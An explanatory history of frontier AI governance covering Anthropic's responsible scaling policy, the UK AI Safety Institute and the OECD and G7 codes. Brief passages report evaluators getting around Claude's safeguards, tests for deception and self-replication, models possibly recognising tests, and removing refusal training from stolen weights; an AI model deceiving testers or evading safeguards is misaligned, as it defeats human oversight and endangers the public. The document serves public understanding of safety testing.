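Testing a model for dangerous abilities does little good unless someone has decided what to do about a bad result. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish such a decision in advance, in its responsible scaling policy (RSP). "Scaling" here means making models more capable, through more compute or better methods.

A company writing an RSP starts by naming a dangerous ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. It then chooses a test that should give warning before any model fully has that ability. It also states which safeguards a model with that ability would need, usually protection against theft of the model weights and misuse by customers. If a model sets off the warning before the safeguards are ready, the company pauses its work until they are.

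Chris Painter, policy director of METR (formerly ARC Evals), writes in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that this "if-then" form appeals to people who disagree about how fast AI will advance. As long as both sides trust the test for dangerous abilities, those who think such abilities are decades away should expect the policy to burden a company very little, and those who think they are close get a plan for dealing with them.

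### Biological weapons and the AI Safety Levels

The first policy, by Anthropic (2023), sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels, under which laboratories must take stricter precautions to work with more dangerous organisms. At biosafety level 1, staff handle microbes that don't make healthy people ill, often on an open bench. At level 4, they handle viruses such as Ebola in sealed rooms, wearing suits with their own air supply. The table applies Anthropic's levels to biological weapons.

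| Level | What the model can do | Security for the model weights | Conditions for using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing dangerous; a chess program, for example | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Gives some weapons information that a search engine doesn't, but too unreliably to be useful | Keeps out opportunistic attackers | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, a published model card |
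| ASL-3 | Makes a catastrophic attack substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks do | Keeps out terrorists and criminal hackers; makes theft expensive even for states | Experts try to get seriously useful help and fail |
| ASL-4 | Not yet defined; perhaps AI has become the main source of risk in the field | To be defined before training an ASL-3 model | To be defined before training an ASL-3 model |

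Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. To check whether a successor could give real help with a biological weapon, testers would first have to get around its training to refuse, because a thief who stole the weights could remove that training cheaply. The policy therefore classed a model as ASL-3 if extra training and tools costing less than 1% of the original training could bring out the ability.

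If a test gave a warning and ASL-3 security was ready, Anthropic would activate it and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and check whether the test had been too sensitive, and if so, write a better one. If the model was close to being dangerous, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model was already dangerous, staff would lock down the weights while executives considered deleting them.

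Before releasing the model, Anthropic would test it again, this time with its refusals and misuse filters switched on. World-class experts would spend at least dozens of hours trying to get dangerous help from it, and Anthropic would release it only if they failed. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

A model might pass the danger point between two tests, so Anthropic tried to build in a margin. It measured progress in "effective compute", which also counts better training methods: a method that halves the compute needed for a given result counts as a doubling. The company would test after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months. It aimed to have the warning go off while the model was still a factor of six short of the danger. If the warning level is T, the worst case is a model that is just below T at one test and almost at 4T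 by the next. The danger lies at 6T, which leaves a margin of

6T ÷ 4T = 1.5

so training could continue for up to 50% more effective compute while staff finished the tests.

The calculation is sound, but it assumes that testers can tell how far a model is from being dangerous, which they could not do with any confidence. Anthropic (2026) admits in a review of the policy's first year that staff had not designed the tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and one round finished three days late. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and dropped the figure of six from the next version of the policy.

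The comparison with laboratories has a similar weakness. A laboratory usually knows which virus it has ordered, and the most dangerous viruses already exist, so scientists can study them. Anthropic was writing rules for models that nobody had built, a task it compared to "building the airplane while flying it". Anthropic also wrote its own safety levels, whereas government health agencies write the biosafety levels for laboratories.

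### Who came up with the idea

The authorship of RSPs is better documented than that of the compute threshold or the testing pledges. Painter says that METR first formulated the request to companies in early 2023, with advice from Paul Christiano and others. He was describing his own organisation's achievement two years later, but Anthropic's policy supports him. The company had little reason to give away credit, yet it described its commitments as being in the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration".

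ARC Evals, now METR, published its own explanation of such policies, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, on 26 September, a week after Anthropic's policy. It credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Painter and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy with help on framing and language. Christiano had also co-written the May 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, which advised developers to delay or pause training after worrying test results. Anthropic probably added the numbered levels, since the ARC Evals explanation has none.

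The two documents differed on what a company should do if its rivals refused to slow down. ARC Evals suggested an escape clause for a company that had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. Such a company might in some circumstances continue scaling, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe. Anthropic's exception was narrower. The company would consider loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe, and in consultation with governments. It added in a footnote that danger from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

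### The dispute of October 2023

Within a month, people worried about AI were arguing over whether RSPs would lead to stronger measures or replace them. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called them "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wanted a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask for that condition to go into an RSP. He hoped that governments would eventually require such policies. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, thought RSPs were a sound compromise with people less worried than he was.

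Some critics objected that an RSP lets a company continue until a test gives a warning, and that tests cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. They wanted to require developers to show that a model was safe. Hubinger replied that researchers could already test for dangerous abilities, though not yet for a model's good intentions, and that every plan for safe AI depended on solving some open problem. The critics doubted that researchers could even test for dangerous abilities, because ruling out misuse would require testers to be as good at drawing out a model's abilities as anyone who might later try.

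Other critics were more concerned with the politics, fearing that officials would see companies setting their own limits and conclude that regulation could wait. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given them some reason to worry when he said on a podcast on 6 October that racing ahead and pausing were opposite extremes and that neither made much sense to him. Hubinger told the critics that he was glad to see people pushing for stronger measures and wanted to help them ask for something concrete.

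ARC Evals conceded part of the political objection on 26 October, when it edited its explanation to say that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". The original had already presented RSPs as practice for broader rules, so the edit mostly changed the emphasis, and it did nothing to make companies keep their promises.

### From one company to twenty

Governments had heard of responsible scaling before ARC Evals explained it in public. A footnote to its September page lists some of the parties it had been consulting. The footnote also links to discussions of responsible scaling in a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and a press release from a California state senator. The phrase therefore probably reached politicians through direct contact.

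OpenAI published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It rated each model from low to critical on four risks: cyberattacks, persuasion, acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would release a model only if every rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing it only if every rating was high or lower. Anthropic gave each model one overall level, so a single dangerous ability determined how the company treated it. Under both policies, the company could release a dangerous model if it judged its own safeguards good enough.

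In May 2024 Britain and South Korea, the hosts of an AI summit in Seoul, announced that 16 companies had promised to write policies of this kind. Each company would decide which risks it considered intolerable, set thresholds for them and explain its safeguards. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. ARC Evals' design very likely influenced these commitments, because it closely resembles them in tying thresholds to safeguards, with stopping as the last resort. But the governments let each company choose its own thresholds, and they set no penalty for breaking the promise.

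Painter counted up to 20 signatories by February 2025, when the policies were due, though some were still publishing theirs. He had seen the policies lead companies to hire more security and safety staff, because executives realised that missing safeguards could one day delay a product. He advises companies on these policies, so he is well informed but has a stake in their success. One person had also told him that a small company of 30 people might have to stop all its research to put the required security in place.

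### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic first revised its policy substantially in October 2024. It stopped treating early signs of self-replication, the subject of ARC's GPT-4 test, as an automatic trigger for ASL-3, and added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. Painter's concerns had also shifted toward AI research, since a model that can improve itself might acquire any of the other dangerous abilities. The revision also reversed the 2023 footnote by stating that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without adequate protection.

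In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained its main commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That month the company activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. It didn't have to pause because it had prepared the safeguards in advance, as the policy intended. Eight days earlier, however, it had narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. The timing still illustrates the critics' point that a company can adjust its own limits as it approaches them.

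In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to pause. The Indian news site Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

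A promise to delay survives in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Such a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI research would have to be advancing at twice its normal pace, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, a year at twice the pace would bring two such gains, or

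9 × 9 = 81

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, and it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one reckless competitor is close behind.

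Anthropic's commitments in the biological weapons example have since changed. If a model could help people with basic scientific training make known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, Anthropic will extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the threat. It recommends that the industry have security that can resist even well-resourced attackers, but does not promise to stop if its own security falls short.

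Many outsiders considered this a broken commitment, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had said that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, said in an interview that RSPs were never meant as a promise to pause regardless of what others did. ARC Evals' escape clause supports his claim about the original idea. But the critics are right about Anthropic's first policy, which explicitly promised a pause and ruled out competitors' behaviour as an excuse. The company had reserved the right to amend the policy with its board's approval, and it did amend it before having to choose between pausing and breaking the rule.

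Anthropic has replaced the promise with reports on the risks of its models, published every three to six months. If its case for continuing depends heavily on the dangers that other companies create anyway, it must say so and get approval from its board and an independent trust. This keeps some of the openness that ARC Evals wanted from a company using the escape clause. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covering a highly capable model omits information important for judging the risk.

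Anthropic also sets itself public safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and it has met some of them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters. The goal required the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such flaws.

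OpenAI weakened its framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category and said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### A voluntary delay and compulsory documents

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and delayed pretraining its next one by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz 2026) reports that the purpose was to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

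Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost time, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). The company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), so investors apparently did not expect much damage. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, and Anthropic can decide when to end it. In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

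Some laws now require companies to publish documents like RSPs. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. California's law also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but does not require those frameworks to include a promise to pause. A developer that promises less therefore has fewer commitments it could violate. Anthropic meets California's requirements in a separate document, so breaking its RSP would not necessarily break the law.

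Amodei now wants legislation to go further and give government agencies, among other powers, the authority to block the training or release of models that reach certain ability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic adopted much the same rule in 2023 and gave it up in 2026, but under Amodei's proposal a government would decide whether the safeguards were good enough, and the rule would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

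## The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute

Amodei now proposes that a government agency decide whether a company's safeguards are good enough. Such an agency would need experts who can test the company's models directly. Britain began hiring such experts in 2023 for a taskforce that ministers had set up mainly to help the country build and use AI. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which has since changed its name.

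| Date | Name | Main purpose at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | Build British capability in AI and bring it safely into public services |
| September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | Evaluate the risks of frontier models |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | Test advanced models, do safety research and share the findings |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute | Similar work, with more emphasis on national security and crime |

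### From national capability to safety testing

The government first mentioned the taskforce in March 2023, in a review of foreign and defence policy published the day before GPT-4 came out. The AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the government, had already recommended something similar. In a memo sent in December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, it urged ministers to act quickly to build national capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

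*The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), a briefing from the following April by a subgroup of the AI Council, listed seven jobs for this national capability. One was to provide a "proving ground" for testing what models could and could not do before deployment. Most of the others concerned economic growth, research and wider use of AI. The December memo is the best candidate for the origin of the taskforce, since it went directly to ministers, who acted on much the same advice three months later. But ChatGPT could also have led ministers to the idea without the council's help.

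On 24 April the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave the taskforce £100 million. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money was for AI infrastructure and for buying AI for public services. The first pilots would start within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" capability (roughly, AI that Britain could build or control itself). Donelan called safety and reliability the greatest capability the country could develop, mainly because they would give businesses and the public the confidence to adopt AI. The announcement included no plan to test companies' models before release.

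Ministers' priorities changed over the next few months. When Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, the three agreed to work with the taskforce on improving public services, though the taskforce would also work on safety. On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair and said that safety research would be a key focus before the autumn summit. By 7 September, when it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, Hogarth described its mission as building a team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. His progress report did not mention buying AI for public services.

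The government made the change permanent in November. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the new institute kept the testing and safety research, while its parent department took over the search for new public-sector uses of AI and the work on British capability. In April, ministers had announced the taskforce's £100 million as money for infrastructure and procurement, but in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) they cited it as proof that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country.

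### What the taskforce borrowed from the vaccine programme

Sunak's government modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had appointed a venture capitalist, Kate Bingham, to lead a team that ordered COVID-19 vaccines before trials had shown which ones worked. Sunak also appointed a chair from outside government with direct access to the prime minister, and promised the same delegated authority and speed.

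Matt Clifford advised ministers on the taskforce while they looked for a chair. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups, and he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder with unusual freedom from government rules. He later represented Sunak in preparations for the summit and became vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board.

Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018. According to the UK government announcement *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

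In April 2023 Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* about "God-like AI", which he thought might escape human control and make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) summarises his requests that companies slow down, cooperate, accept some government oversight and spend more on alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The essay appeared a month after the government first mentioned the taskforce, so it cannot explain why ministers created the taskforce. It is better evidence of how the taskforce's purpose changed. Ministers presumably knew Hogarth's views when they chose him, and they gave new prominence to safety research when they announced his appointment.

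Hogarth reported to both Sunak and the technology secretary, but his authority was more ordinary than the comparison with vaccines suggested. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) acknowledged in its first progress report that it was subject to the same Treasury controls as the rest of its department, and that the department's most senior civil servant was responsible for the taskforce's spending. Hogarth's main advantage was probably Sunak's personal support.

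That support helped with hiring. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years' experience between them. Five people with ten years each would reach that total, but the recruits had worked at places such as DeepMind, Microsoft and the Center for AI Safety, which could pay more or offer better computers. Sunak also gave up a senior member of his own office, Ollie Ilott, to direct the taskforce. Ilott had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic.

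The former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague pointed out in June 2023 that the comparison with vaccines had limits. The Vaccine Taskforce had a clear job, to buy vaccines as soon as possible, whereas the AI taskforce first had to work out where it could be useful and had to deal with many more government departments. It also had less bargaining power. Vaccine manufacturers wanted large British orders, but the leading AI companies had little need for a share of £100 million, so the taskforce depended on their goodwill.

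### The Sentinel proposal

The institute resembles a national laboratory that Blair and Hague (2023) proposed in *A New National Purpose*. The laboratory, which they provisionally called Sentinel, would test advanced AI and find ways to understand and control it. The table compares their plan with the institute that the government launched five months later.

| | Sentinel, June 2023 | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 |
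|---|---|---|
| Main work | Testing and safety research | Testing and safety research |
| Leadership | A technical expert, such as the head of a frontier AI laboratory | An investor as chair and a civil servant as director |
| Money | Enough to work at the cutting edge; DeepMind's budget of about £1 billion a year was the comparison | Initially £100 million |
| Legal freedom | Similar to ARIA's, with new legislation if necessary | No new legislation |
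| Part in regulation | The "brain" of a British and an international regulator | None; it advises those who regulate |
| Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI | Loses the funding for its AI work to Sentinel | Becomes a close partner |

Blair and Hague published their report on 13 June, when the taskforce already had a name and a budget, so they cannot have inspired its creation. They praised the taskforce and proposed Sentinel as a separate institution. One of their main recommendations for the taskforce was that its head report directly to the prime minister, but the government had already promised in April that the taskforce would report to him and the technology secretary. Sunak had also announced on 12 June that leading companies would give Britain early access to their models.

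Blair and Hague might still have influenced the taskforce's purpose. The government announced Hogarth's appointment five days after their report, and both men were well enough connected to have shared their ideas with ministers before publication. But the institute lacks Sentinel's most distinctive features, such as its place inside a regulator and its legal freedoms. The features that the institute and Sentinel share also appeared in other proposals. The AI Council had suggested a proving ground in April. Hogarth himself called for an international agency to research advanced AI, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, according to a newspaper column that Today in the Markets reposted. Blair and Hague also compared Sentinel to CERN. At most, they probably strengthened a change of direction that had already begun.

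The source of the institute's testing methods is better documented. Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, joined the taskforce's advisory board, alongside the head of GCHQ (Britain's electronic intelligence agency) and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. ARC Evals agreed to help assess future models before the summit. Jeff Alstott's team at RAND also worked with the taskforce. In November the government listed "loss of control" among the institute's four areas for early tests. Its examples included deceiving people and replicating autonomously, which ARC had tested for in GPT-4. The similar tests, the partnership and the shared personnel suggest that the institute's methods came from the same small group of researchers.

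### "Early or priority access"

Sunak got the companies to cooperate before anyone had decided what they would provide. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that at the May meeting in Downing Street he persuaded Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei to let his government test their latest models before release. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), published that day, confirms that they discussed "existential threats" but does not mention access to models. The companies may have finalised the pledge later, or the government may have waited to announce it.

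Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that Sunak asked the executives why they had signed a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is dated 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak might have heard about the statement while its organisers were collecting signatures, or the sources might have confused this meeting with a later conversation. Their account is therefore weak evidence that the statement prompted the access pledge.

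On 12 June Sunak told a technology conference in London that the companies would provide "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. His staff were still working out whether this meant receiving the models' weights, running the models on secure government computers, or only getting a link to a model on a company's servers.

The government asked the companies for their models' weights, which would have let its researchers examine a model's internal workings, or remove its training to refuse dangerous requests, without relying on the developer. The companies refused because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and if they gave them to one government, others would expect the same. Officials soon realised that a chat interface was enough to run the tests they had planned, so they dropped the request, and some privately admitted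 that making it had been a mistake.

They still worried that company staff would watch the tests and learn how to make a model pass without making it safer. Under a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep records of the institute's tests on their servers or require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, testers kept classified information out of the models. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one because the same laboratory skills would apply to both. This is a sensible way to measure general skill, but it could miss knowledge that applies only to the dangerous virus.

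*Our First Year*, a November 2024 post by Ilott and Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models. TIME found that it had tested at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two people told the magazine that the institute had found no significant new risks in Gemini Ultra. British and American researchers who jointly tested a version of Claude found that they could routinely get around its safeguards.

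The institute often keeps its results secret, and does not always disclose whether a company acted on them. That makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much safer its work has made the models. The government said in 2023 that the institute would not declare any model safe or take responsibility for a release. Irving told TIME that the science was too weak to rule out every danger, and that only the companies could run some of the necessary experiments. He added that the institute would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

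### The American institute and the international network

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit. The Biden administration put it inside NIST, the standards agency, which did not want to enforce AI safety rules but was better suited to testing models and writing guidance. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, promised in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the two institutes would work "in lockstep".

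The British institute had about ten times as much money as the American one, according to TIME, which described the Americans' offices in Maryland and Colorado as mouldy. The American institute had the advantage that most leading developers were American, and Britain had little legal power over them. In October 2024 Biden told the American institute to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations.

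The Trump administration changed both the name and the purpose of the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. The center still makes voluntary agreements with companies and studies the use of AI in cyberattacks and weapons. But Lutnick also asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which made it partly an advocate for the companies it tests.

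Other governments copied the idea. By November 2024, Ilott and Leung counted ten institutes in an international network that was about to hold its first meeting. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) names France and Japan among its examples and notes that Britain often helped set up the new bodies. The idea spread easily partly because a government could open an institute without first passing a law or deciding how to regulate AI.

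### From safety to security

Britain dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name four months before the United States did. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, in Munich on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it better reflected the institute's work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse of AI.

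Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would stop working on bias, free speech and "the risks of AI". Dropping the work on bias was a change from 2023, when the government promised to test models for biased outputs and effects on democracy. Saying that the institute would stop working on "the risks of AI" was an exaggeration, because the risk of AI helping people build biological weapons remained near the top of Kyle's list. The change of name came with a new agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ministers were therefore seeking investment from a company whose models their institute tested, which gave them a reason to avoid offending it.

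Kyle told the institute to test models from any country, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. It needs no company's permission to test these, and it has their weights, a kind of access it could not get in 2023. The AI Security Institute has since found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, can hack about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If a test of a closed model reveals a dangerous hacking ability, defenders may therefore have less than half a year to prepare before criminals can download a model with a similar ability.

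By 2026 several of the people who built the institute were working close to the prime minister again. The government's website now lists the AI Security Institute as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that year, created a new AI Taskforce. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott would lead it. In September Leung became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the new taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

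According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the institute was evaluating the latest models that October and helping the National Cyber Security Centre plan for serious incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

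The institute's legal position has hardly changed since 2023. Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, which would give it more power and independence. Two years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri found that it still could not compel a company to share a model. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but this request was not legally binding.

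## The OECD AI Principles and the G7 Hiroshima process

Governments had been making non-binding requests of AI developers since May 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI Principles. The OECD is an organisation where governments, mostly of rich democracies, compare policies and agree on common standards. In October 2023 the G7 governments (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, together with the European Union) issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and presented it as building on the Principles. Most of the code's clauses are much closer to the promises companies had made to the White House that July than to the Principles.

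### Five principles and a definition

The OECD's committee on digital policy decided in May 2018 to form an expert group. The group of more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. In March, the committee approved a draft based on the group's work, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019, according to the background note in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). All 36 OECD members signed, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

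Under the five principles, AI should benefit people and the planet; respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge its results; be robust, secure and safe; and have someone accountable for it. The OECD also makes five recommendations to governments, which should invest in research, support shared data and computing infrastructure, adapt their rules to allow experiments, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally. The OECD treats the whole text as a political commitment without legal force.

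In June 2019, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. The principles were easy to endorse because they required governments to do very little. The G20 includes China, India and Russia, which are not OECD members, so rival governments had now endorsed much the same list.

The OECD's clearest contribution to later law was its definition of an AI system. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". Congress put almost the same words into a 2020 law on AI research, and Biden's order of October 2023 took its definition from that law. Nine days after he signed the order, the OECD revised its definition. It added "content" to the list of outputs, to make clear that the definition covered generative AI, and replaced "real"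 with "physical". The EU's AI Act uses the revised wording. These close matches are good evidence that American and European legislators both started from the OECD's text.

Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence. "Trustworthy" and "human-centred" recur in later documents, and in September 2023 the G7's digital ministers linked both ideas to the OECD's text. But an EU expert group had published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in April 2019, a month before the Principles.

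The OECD also had permanent staff working on AI. In 2020 it opened an online observatory of national AI policies and set up a network of outside experts, and in 2022 it created a working party on AI governance. The G7 therefore did not have to create an office when it wanted a survey of its members in 2023.

The Principles applied equally to a spam filter and a frontier model. They had no threshold to single out the most capable models, and nobody could penalise a company or government for ignoring them. AI systems were not to pose "unreasonable" safety risks, but the Principles included no test for what was unreasonable. The expert group had little reason to write special rules for frontier AI. It last met in February 2019, the month OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs.

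In May 2024 the OECD revised the Principles to deal with disinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability. It also asked for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. This is the nearest the Principles come to the worries about losing control of AI that had spread in 2023, so here the 2023 debate may have influenced the Principles rather than the reverse.

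### From Hiroshima to a draft code

G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023 and asked for discussions on generative AI by the end of the year. The topics they suggested, according to Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), included governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. The list did not mention weapons or self-replication. A working group would cooperate with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum of governments and experts.

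Within two weeks, on 31 May, Margrethe Vestager, a senior EU official, announced a separate plan for the EU and the United States to draft a voluntary code covering risk audits and transparency and propose it jointly to the G7. Covington's *EU and US lawmakers agree to draft AI Code of Conduct* reports her reasoning that the AI Act would take too long to have effect and the EU needed to act at once. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* dates the Commission's work on the code to that announcement.

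OECD staff sent the G7 members a questionnaire and wrote up the answers in July and August. Canada's privacy commissioner told a parliamentary committee that disinformation had worried the members most and that privacy came third (openparliament.ca, 2023). The ministers' summary of the survey mentions both, along with copyright, fairness, security and safety.

On 7 September the ministers published ten draft principles for developers (G7 2023). Eight of the ten covered the same subjects as the eight White House commitments made 48 days earlier. The other two concerned risk management policies and technical standards. The ministers said they were still considering copyright and data protection, and by October these had become an eleventh principle.

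The G7 leaders welcomed the finished Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on 30 October, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI. Each document has eleven points (CAIDP, *Hiroshima AI Process*), and the Code explains in more detail what developers should do.

### What the Code took from the White House commitments

The table compares the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* with the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the full text of the July commitments.

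| Action in the G7 Code | July commitment | Details that appear in both |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find and reduce risks, including before release | 1 | Weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias, in that order |
| 2. Find and fix flaws after release | 4 | "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report flaws |
| 3. Publish reports on systems | 6 | "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" |
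| 4. Share information about risks | 2 | Attempts to get round safeguards; a joint body to develop standards |
| 5. Adopt and disclose risk management policies | None | |
| 6. Protect systems from theft and misuse | 3 | Limited access to unreleased model weights; a programme to detect insider threats |
| 7. Help users identify AI-generated content | 5 | A label that identifies the model but need not identify the user |
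| 8. Research ways to reduce risks | 7 | Bias, privacy and the protection of children |
| 9. Use AI on the world's greatest challenges | 8 | Climate change; training for students and workers |
| 10. Develop international technical standards | None | Commitments 2 and 5 mention standards in passing |
| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | None | |

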